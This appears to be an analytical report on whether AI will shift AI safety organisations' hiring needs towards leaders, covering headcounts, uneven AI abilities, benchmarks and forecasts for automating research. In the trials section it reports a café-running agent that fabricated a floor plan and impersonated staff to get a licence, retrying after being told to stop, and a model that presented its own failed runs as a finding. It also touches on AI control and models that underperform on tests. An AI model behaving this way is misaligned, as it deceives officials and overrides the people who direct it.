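# When AI Changes the Demand for AI Safety Staff: Uneven Progress, Slower Progress and the Need for Leaders

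## The claim that AI safety will run short of leaders

AI safety is the field of research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its members worry most about the largest harms: people using AI to build new weapons or seize power, and AI systems acting against human interests and escaping correction. A handful of small institutes worked on the subject in the 2000s, but most of today's organisations opened after 2020.

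Many people in AI safety now expect AI to change whom they need to hire, because AI systems are taking over tasks that junior researchers used to do, such as writing code. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring, Zurek (2026) concluded that recent AI progress is shifting the field's needs towards experienced staff and that the need for juniors will probably keep falling. This conclusion can easily lead to a stronger claim, that AI safety will soon have plenty of capacity to do the work but too few people to direct it.

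### The field and its size

Technical researchers study how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend, and how to detect when they don't. Some work on interpretability, examining the inside of a model to see how it arrives at an answer. Others work on AI control, designing safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get round them. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. Policy staff draft rules and standards, advise officials and lobby for laws. Grantmakers decide which projects receive philanthropic money, and also start projects by identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. Operations staff keep all of this running, and "fieldbuilders" organise the fellowships through which many researchers enter the field.

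Some of these people work at the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work in university groups or at nonprofits such as METR, which tests models, and Redwood Research, which specialises in AI control. Governments employ a smaller number, at bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

The usual figure for the whole field, about 1,100 full-time staff, comes from a single forum post of September 2025. Its writer listed 70 technical organisations and 45 that work on policy, governance and advocacy, then estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. The technical organisations came to roughly 600 and the others to roughly 500. The same writer's 2022 estimate was 400 in total. The writer found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, and based the staff numbers on team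 pages, LinkedIn and the volume of published work. By the writer's own account, the last step in estimating those numbers was an intuitive guess.

Readers soon found both overcounts and undercounts in the list. Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 staff, but a member counted about 18 technical staff there. It gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a think tank, reports more than 35 staff, while the list has 10. Some of that gap may be deliberate, since the writer tried to count only the people at each organisation who focus on AI safety.

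The number of safety staff at AI companies is the biggest uncertainty. The two lists give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 105 people combined. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at those three companies and xAI. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, the total was about 373, or 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000. The column doesn't define "safety role", so the total may mix alignment researchers with people who do quite different jobs. Even so, replacing the forum post's number with Olson's would alone raise the estimate for the field to nearly 1,400.

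A better count does not seem to exist. In spring 2026 Zurek listed a reliable headcount for the year among the things somebody ought to publish, and named a 2023 estimate as the latest good one. In May 2026 a team leader at the large funder Coefficient Giving published a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. One commenter on it projected the 2025 figure forward to about 1,400. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low, because the 2025 lists had missed company staff and academics. The projection also relies on a growth curve that is too slow. The 2025 post fitted that curve by assuming that every organisation had been at its 2025 size since it was founded, which makes the early totals too large. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals instead overstates growth, because the later lists include organisations that the earlier one overlooked.

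Much of the remaining disagreement is about which work counts as AI safety. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites the 1,100 figure but calls it a likely undercount because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The article's own estimate is "a few thousand people". The same nonprofit's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control alone at around 1,000. These estimates are compatible, and a range of 1,100 to a few thousand is about as precise as anyone can be.

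For a question about leaders, how people are spread across organisations and career stages matters more than how many there are. The 2025 lists contain a little over a hundred organisations with about ten people each on average, and more than half of the technical groups have five people or fewer. Zurek cites an estimate of only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. In 2026 alone, 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish technical research fellowships, which is more than the forum post's count of everyone in the field. So there are many heads of very small organisations, presumably few managers below them, and a great many people at the start of their careers.

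### Doing the work and directing it

Suppose a team of five at a testing nonprofit wants to know whether a new model deliberately underperforms when it can tell it is being tested. Before anyone writes code, somebody has to decide that this question, rather than another, deserves three months of work, and divide it into parts that five people can work on at once. When the model scores oddly low in chemistry, somebody has to judge whether it is holding back or the team's scoring script has a mistake. And when the report goes to the company that built the model, somebody has to answer for its contents.

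All of that is directing work, which means choosing what to do, dividing it up, judging the results and answering for them. Execution work is carrying out a task that someone has already defined, which here means writing the scoring script, putting two thousand questions to the model and drawing the charts. AI labour is work that AI systems do and that an organisation would otherwise need staff for. If a coding agent writes the scoring script overnight, the team has used AI labour for execution. If the agent also proposed the research question, and the team had good reason to trust its choice, the team would have begun to use AI labour for directing work.

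Most jobs involve both directing and executing. The junior researcher who notices that the chemistry result comes from a bug is briefly directing, and the team lead who fixes a chart is executing. Leadership roles are the jobs that consist mainly of directing: founders, executives, chiefs of staff, research managers, programme managers and senior operations staff. A 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours describes several of them. A chief operating officer helps make strategic decisions and builds the systems that carry them out. A chief of staff takes over parts of an executive's work, such as a hiring round, so that the executive can attend to something more urgent. A research manager plans and oversees projects, and needs to understand the research, though less deeply than the researchers do. Organisations report that such posts are hard to fill.

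### What "demand" means

People who say the field needs leaders may mean any of three things. They may be referring to funded posts that organisations are trying to fill, to what managers say they lack, or to the number of capable leaders it would take to bring the risks from AI down to an acceptable level, whether or not anyone is offering to pay them.

Vacancies are the easiest sign of a shortage to count, but also the easiest to misread. Epoch AI, a research group that has studied AI companies' job postings, cautions that postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has, so twenty openings could belong to a large, growing team or to a new one. Managers' reports include needs that are never advertised, but outsiders can hardly check them. It is hardest to determine how many people the problem requires. 80,000 Hours compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, a single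 environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and with the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. AI safety looks small by comparison, but that doesn't establish how large the field would have to be or how many of its members should be leaders.

The hiring round behind *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is a good example of how the three can differ. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion of its main funder's money to AI work in 2026. The team leader wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually meant that money would go unspent for another year. The organisation extended its deadline because too few people had applied. Yet the same roles received more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that a commenter later posted.

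Both statements can be true, because Coefficient Giving counts only the applicants who clear its bar, and it routinely ends rounds with fewer hires than it had planned. When a round closes, the unfilled vacancies disappear, but managers are still just as short of staff. Several commenters asked why the organisation did not lower the bar. The team leader said one reason is that managers' time is scarce too. Part of the apparent shortage of grantmakers is therefore a shortage of people to manage them.

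The commenters disagreed about whether the problem requires more grantmakers. The one who had projected 1,400 staff assumed about 50 grantmakers, which left each with only 28 people to look after, and wondered whether some of them should be doing other work. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the calculation should count the people who could work in AI safety if somebody funded them, and that finding founders for new organisations takes far more time than judging applications. Another commenter pointed to a fund that takes on temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Counting job adverts or polling managers could not settle the dispute, because it depends on how much good an additional grantmaker would do.

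An organisation can also need a leader even though it has no vacancy and the post looks filled from outside. Zurek describes how an organisation that cannot find a new head may end up with a researcher who steps in out of duty.

### The argument in five premises

The case for preparing leaders ahead of time depends on two dates and a length of time. The shift date is the date from which AI does so much execution work that an organisation's tightest constraint is people to direct it. The end date is the date from which AI is as good at directing the work as the organisation's own managers. Lead time is the time from deciding to recruit or train a leader to having one who is effective in the role. All three can differ between organisations. For example, a group whose work is mostly code might reach its shift date well before a group that lobbies legislators.

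1. AI takes over execution work in safety before it takes over directing work. Its abilities are uneven, and the tasks that someone has already defined are the ones it learns to do first.
2. This raises the need for people who direct. An organisation with cheap AI labour can run many more projects at once, and each of them still needs someone to choose it, check it and answer for it.
3. Such people are slow to find and train.
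4. Preparation must therefore begin at least one lead time before the shift date.
5. The shift date is uncertain, and it may come later than prominent forecasts say.

A shortage of leaders could also arise even if AI labour played no part. 80,000 Hours suspects that senior posts, already hard to fill, will become harder to fill because philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years, and organisations cannot absorb such sums without managers. So if senior posts become harder to fill in 2027, that alone will not confirm the first two premises.

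The fourth premise can be expressed using the shift date S, the end date E and the lead time L. An organisation must begin preparing by S − L, and additional human leaders are most valuable from S to E, a period of length E − S. For example, an organisation with a lead time of two years and a shift date at the start of 2029 must begin by the start of 2027. If the end date is the middle of 2029, two years of preparation yield six months of the intended work. If it is the start of 2035, they yield six years. If the shift date slips to 2032, the leaders it began training in 2027 are ready three years early, and it must find other uses for them or lose them. Waiting until the shift was obvious would have avoided this problem, but under the original dates it would have left the organisation without those leaders until 2031.

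## Why AI does some work well and similar work badly

The premise that AI takes over execution work before directing work relies on AI's abilities being uneven, and there is plenty of evidence of this in the newest models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in a general ranking of AI models (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The same month, Hong tested both and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

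### What jaggedness means

Jaggedness means large differences in how well one AI system does tasks that people find about equally hard. The term comes from a 2023 experiment in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic assignments to 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. About half the consultants did 18 small tasks involved in developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

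The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to prompting. The answers from consultants with GPT-4 still scored higher for coherence. The researchers chose this problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such tasks are. But it shows that skilled people may not notice when a task in their own field is beyond the AI's abilities.

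Two years later Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in a talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that the unevenness might last. She pointed out that the best models of 2024 could answer about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed counting objects in an image among the things that leading systems got wrong.

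The gaps have since become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to turn W. H. Auden's notoriously demanding 1941 literature course into an enjoyable website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Once Mollick complained, the model fixed each problem in minutes, but it had not noticed either one itself.

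People often confuse jaggedness with unreliability, which means failing at the same task some of the time. The team from the previous section, which wants to know whether a model deliberately underperforms, might use a coding agent that always writes the scoring script correctly and always misreads the strange chemistry result. That agent is jagged but consistent. An agent that gets each task right seven times in ten is unreliable but not jagged.

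A single accuracy score can hide this difference. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. It might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a manager can hand those over, or it might fail at any task 30% of the time, so somebody has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined separated the two cases. When the team measured reliability directly, they found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen dramatically.

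Jaggedness also differs from a lack of generality. A chess program lacks generality because it can only play chess. Today's models will attempt almost anything a person can do on a computer, but with very mixed results. Jaggedness differs from slow adoption too, which concerns how people use AI. Factory owners took about 40 years to reorganise their buildings around electric power, and a research group may likewise keep giving its staff work that AI could already do well. An organisation's low use of AI for some kind of work is therefore only weak evidence that AI is bad at it.

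### Training on work that a computer can check

The main explanation for jaggedness is how companies train their models. Developers have a model attempt a problem many times. A program checks each attempt, and training then adjusts the model to make whatever led to success more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, works best when the check is fast, cheap to run and correct, and also measures partial progress.

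Code suits this method very well because a computer can test a program in seconds, repeat this thousands of times, and get a clear result each time. A decision to have a five-person team spend three months on one research question is much harder to judge. The results may not be clear until months later, if ever, and a good outcome may have been luck, since nobody can rerun the three months with a different question to compare. Developers can therefore collect very little training data about such decisions.

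Commercial interest also favors coding. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin explained that AI companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill because the training works there, programmers are expensive, and the companies want AI that speeds up their own research. He also said that METR and many others have observed that the density of feedback is the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest.

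Toner gives other causes too, and several of them concern leadership roles. A model can read a whole code base because it is text. It is much harder to give a model everything that a colleague of Toner's knows about managing the centre's finances, which involves several awkward university portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to call for an exception. An agent that deals with the public also has to cope with people who are trying to trick it, whereas a scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed. And some work that looks purely intellectual is easier for someone who has a body, or who at least has known the people involved for a long time. Toner doubts that an AI able to befriend one person by text could soon match an experienced executive on a video call with a roomful of people who want different things. A head of operations or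 an executive director deals with all of these difficulties, so their jobs might be slow to automate even if somebody solved the feedback problem.

The feedback explanation doesn't settle how far skills carry over from one kind of work to another. Perhaps a model that learns to write large programs also learns to plan, notice its mistakes and drop a bad approach. If so, training on checkable work might be enough to make it good at messy work too. If skills carry over only weakly, models would become superb programmers but remain mediocre at running a small business or a research programme. Wiblin found almost no public evidence on how much skills carry over, though the companies may know more from their own experiments.

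### Time horizons and the rule of thirds

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from the checkable end of the range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs the agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the curve gives the chance of success as

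1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that anyone could leave it alone for two hours.

By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, although METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also bases its human times on people who are new to each task. Wiblin thinks it plausible that someone who already knew the software would sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would make the same AI look much less impressive.

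METR found that GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length, rather than being close to 50% on each. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Wiblin describes this as METR's rule of thumb for tasks at any model's 50% horizon. "Always" is slightly loose, because METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs about half the time. Still, the pattern means that a model's performance is uneven even within well-specified technical work.

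Under the rule of thirds, extra attempts help only with the tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds, so no number of attempts can raise the share of completed tasks above two-thirds. In a job of twelve such tasks, the model could not replace the whole job, because a person would still have to do four. If the model instead had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time.

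AI does worse on projects in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a project has five steps, and each has a one-in-three chance of being one the model can never do. If those chances are independent, the model has only a 13% chance of being able to finish the project alone, even with unlimited attempts at each step. Steps in the same project tend to be similar, which would raise that chance, but not above two-thirds. Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to tell which one worked. A test suite can do that for code, but judging an organisation's strategy usually takes a person.

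As time horizons lengthen, AI will become able to do many tasks that are impossible for it today. At any given moment, though, an organisation needs people who can recognise in time which tasks AI never completes, and take them over.

### Trials of messy work

A messy task has unclear goals, many possible actions, and late or ambiguous feedback. Most directing work is like this, and researchers have found it hard to test.

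GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks near the clean end of the range. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from real estate to financial advice, wrote computer-based tasks typical of their work, and graders compared AI answers with human ones. At first the best models won about 40% of the comparisons. By July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. By then the graders were AI systems rather than people, and people might have been less generous. But the AI graders had preferred the human answers less than a year earlier, so the improvement is real. It also suggests that AI can improve at work that a program can't mark, since the tasks have no automatic right answer. However, GDPval gives the model a task that somebody has already defined, so it mainly tests execution.

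By contrast, the best model in early November scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark covering 11 specialised fields, including chip design, law and alignment. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), an update later that month, put GPT-6.2 Astra in the lead but judged it bad at software engineering, so the usual rule that coding comes first doesn't hold for every model. GDPx is hard by design, so a low score may reflect difficulty as much as messiness.

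Epoch's trial is closer to the concerns of AI safety organisations, because Epoch is a small research group. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work.

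The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information in a chart. A manager needs to catch such mistakes, as they would if an employee made them.

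Other trials put AI in charge of a business. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Wiblin reports that models finished with around $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Lack of skill explains only part of this gap, since some newer models earn less because their training has made them unwilling to use cut-throat tactics. The winning strategy is also odd, as it involves persuading suppliers to almost give their goods away. But the models rarely stop to work out how to play the game, as a sensible person would.

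The AI Village gives groups of AI models real-world projects. By July 2026, the models had raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and drawn 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models hallucinated and lost track of their tasks. Newer ones do better but spend far too much time planning. Some failures are basic. In the merchandise project, Toner recounts, Google's Gemini reported a series of technical bugs, nearly all of which happened because it couldn't click in the right place.

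Andon Labs has tested AI agents by putting them in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating. It also invented the floor plan in that application, and bought 120 eggs though the café had no way to cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café took $10,378 in sales, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

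The shop's agent, Luna, is decent at daily operations but does almost no long-term planning. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new businesses with human owners also lose money, and Andon Labs has no human-run café for comparison. Mona's conduct is more worrying than the losses, because whoever directs an organisation is accountable for what it does.

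AA-Briefcase, which appeared in mid-2026, sets models a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. Claude Fable 5 performed best, but met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks. This all-or-nothing scoring may understate how useful the model is. A model with an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would also meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. Such a model could still be very useful to a manager if someone found and fixed the three or so things it got wrong.

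No one has yet reported how well the newest models run a business from start to finish. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch one that would earn $20,000 a year with 20 minutes of his time each month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the trial before launch, partly because he feared that customers would pay for a poor service. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week would make it a serious attempt.

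### Whether the gap is narrowing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite rapid progress wherever success is easy to check, and their own trial of open-ended research, in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. The trial is good evidence that the gap exists but weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would take several rounds of the same test, which they plan to run.

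A model can look hopeless at long projects shortly before it becomes good at them. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many in the industry thought AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or could learn continually as people do. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, though as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on any of the supposed obstacles. More training had made errors at each step rarer, and a small change in the error rate has a large effect on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time.

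ARC-AGI-3, another example, consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%. By September, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that OpenAI had built around the model. Models improved similarly at the strategy game Slay the Spire. The best models struggled to beat it, but six months later they won more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty.

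These cases are a reason to be wary of calling any weakness permanent. But they involve games, where players learn who won, and most of directing work provides no such feedback. The cases therefore fit the feedback explanation as well as the view that every gap will close. Epoch's experience is more relevant. It removed a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it has partly automated that step in its daily work. But that task was among the better-defined ones.

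Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. If one horizon is 100 minutes, another is 2 minutes, and both double every four months, then after two years they are about 107 hours and 2 hours. The difference has grown from 98 minutes to more than 100 hours, but the longer horizon is still 50 times the shorter one, and the weaker skill is still about 23 months behind.

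Even this comparison uses benchmarks that a computer can score, so we can learn little from it about messy work. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also tested agents on somewhat more realistic tasks. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but METR found little evidence that they were improving more slowly on the more realistic ones. The paper does not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

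None of the current trials can settle the dispute. GDPval changed its graders, the AI Village keeps changing its projects and setup, and Epoch drops the tasks that AI has mastered, which holds down scores on the remaining tasks. Wiblin, who thinks AI has gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work, doubts that it makes sense to say a model has improved 20% at one kind of task and 10% at the other. A better test would give the same messy assignments to experienced managers and several generations of models, and have human graders score the work without knowing who produced it. This would be slow, because a strategy can take a year to show results, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones tested.

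The delay between the two kinds of work matters most to an organisation deciding whether to train leaders, because it roughly sets the time between the shift date and the end date. If AI's time horizon for directing work were also 40 to 100 times shorter than its horizon for coding, and both kept doubling every four months, the delay would be 21 to 27 months. Nobody has measured a time horizon for directing work, so the real delay could be much shorter or much longer.

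## Which parts of safety research AI takes over first

The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Experiments since then, including some in which AI agents did safety research, suggest a slightly different division. AI already produces good research ideas when given a reliable way to score them, but does badly when it has to judge for itself whether a result is good.

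### The steps of a project

The team of five from the earlier example wants to know whether a new model deliberately underperforms in tests. The table gives a rough idea of how someone could check each step of their project and how long each check would take.

| Step | How to check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | See whether the answer changes what anyone does | Months or years |
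| Designing the test | Try it on a model that someone has trained to underperform | Days or weeks |
| Coding | Run software tests | Seconds |
| Running the experiment | Search the logs for errors and repeat part of the run | Minutes or hours |
| Interpreting the results | Think of other explanations and test each one | Days or weeks |
| Writing up | Compare each claim with the data | Hours |
| Deciding what follows | Wait to see whether the model causes harm | Possibly too long |

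If AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, it should start by taking over coding and running experiments, and end with choosing questions and deciding what follows. Design and interpretation should fall in between, and forecasters disagree most about those. Epoch AI has tried to break AI research down much more finely, into more than sixty tasks, and has used its own judgment to rate how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

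Even in coding, some bad decisions would pass every software test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. In this team's project, that mistake could ruin the results even though the code would run without errors.

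### Forecasts of the order

Five properties of a task determine how quickly AI automates it, according to David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). They are whether someone can easily check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast and direct the feedback is, how much training data exists for it, and how many fields it combines. Africa, who works at Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks these properties tend to occur together and uses them to sort alignment research into four groups.

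In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all specified technical work, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a new test for flattery, would come next. If time horizons kept doubling about every 129 days, AI could do roughly week-long projects of this kind by mid-2027, though not a full cycle of research.

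Africa was more sceptical about AI's ability to do formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, researchers who worry that a model might only pretend to share its makers' aims have to define this exactly enough that a test would measure the right thing. Africa thought AI might make people about twice as good at this work by giving them a partner to test ideas on, but expected no sudden jump within 18 months (before September 2027). Judging what the whole field should work on would probably be the last task AI took over.

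Africa admitted that the evidence for these last two forecasts was weak. There were no good benchmarks of formalisation, and the main evidence on strategic judgment was that nobody had claimed AI could do it. Africa also tentatively estimated that well-scoped mathematics and theory would lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months.

Another forecast, from a post on a forum for alignment researchers, compares safety research with capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. The writer scored ten research areas on seven factors to predict the order in which they would start to progress ten times as fast as they do now. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10 and the safety areas 5.21. Agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) scored highest at 7.35, followed by efficient training at 7.09. Within safety, tests for dangerous capabilities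 scored highest at 5.93, followed by AI control at 5.78 and interpretability at 5.53. Scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't easily judge, scored 4.76, and alignment theory came last at 4.04.

Capabilities research offers clearer feedback and involves more engineering than safety research, and companies have more reason to automate it. A misaligned AI might also sabotage safety research in particular. But safety research needs less computing power, so extra labour should speed it up more. The forecast's one exception is work on better algorithms for initial training, which is mainly constrained by computing power and therefore scored below three of the safety areas.

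The writer spent about a week on the forecast and averaged personal ratings with those of three chatbots. The writer warned that the result depends heavily on how much weight each factor gets, and doubling the weight on computing power would indeed shrink the gap between the two averages from 1.24 points to about 0.15. The order would also matter much less if an advance in AI sped up every area at nearly the same time, which might happen.

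The order in which AI takes over parts of safety research is probably more robust, because testing gives better feedback than theory and involves more engineering. Progress also depends heavily on the steps that AI can't do. If people still do 30% of a field's work at the old pace, the field would move only about 3.3 times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly.

### Why alignment research is hard to check

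In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In much capabilities research, the main question is whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experts ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is correct, and they have a good record of answering such questions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, experts can do little except think about the work, and their record is much worse.

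A lot of alignment research is normal science by this standard, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual work is harder to automate, and it is also a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using that labour to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how models behave when they move from tasks that people can judge to tasks that people can't.

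Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at the AI Security Institute, are more worried. A capabilities team can train a model, measure it and try again, but an alignment team can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. It has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody must judge what the results imply about how the powerful model would behave.

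Somebody must also combine the results, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests, each with a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, such a model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them all, but if they all share the same blind spot, that chance rises to 50%. AI labour could make this problem worse, because copies of one model may share blind spots, and because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds them.

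AI's safety assessments may look as good as those of an organisation's best people well before they are. The organisation could then wrongly believe it had reached its end date and hand over the directing work too early.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company uses AI. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's code base, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had doubted an earlier claim of 90%. The share depends on which code is counted, and Anthropic explains that its leaders' figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only merged code.

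The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

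Claude has improved most clearly at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the researcher or the model had made the better suggestion. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

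This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly in a share p of their decisions and well in the rest, the model's overall share of wins would be roughly

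0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

If p is 10%, the model wins about 24% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The judge also knew that the human choice had led to a detour, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares models on the same moments. It suggests that their judgment is improving.

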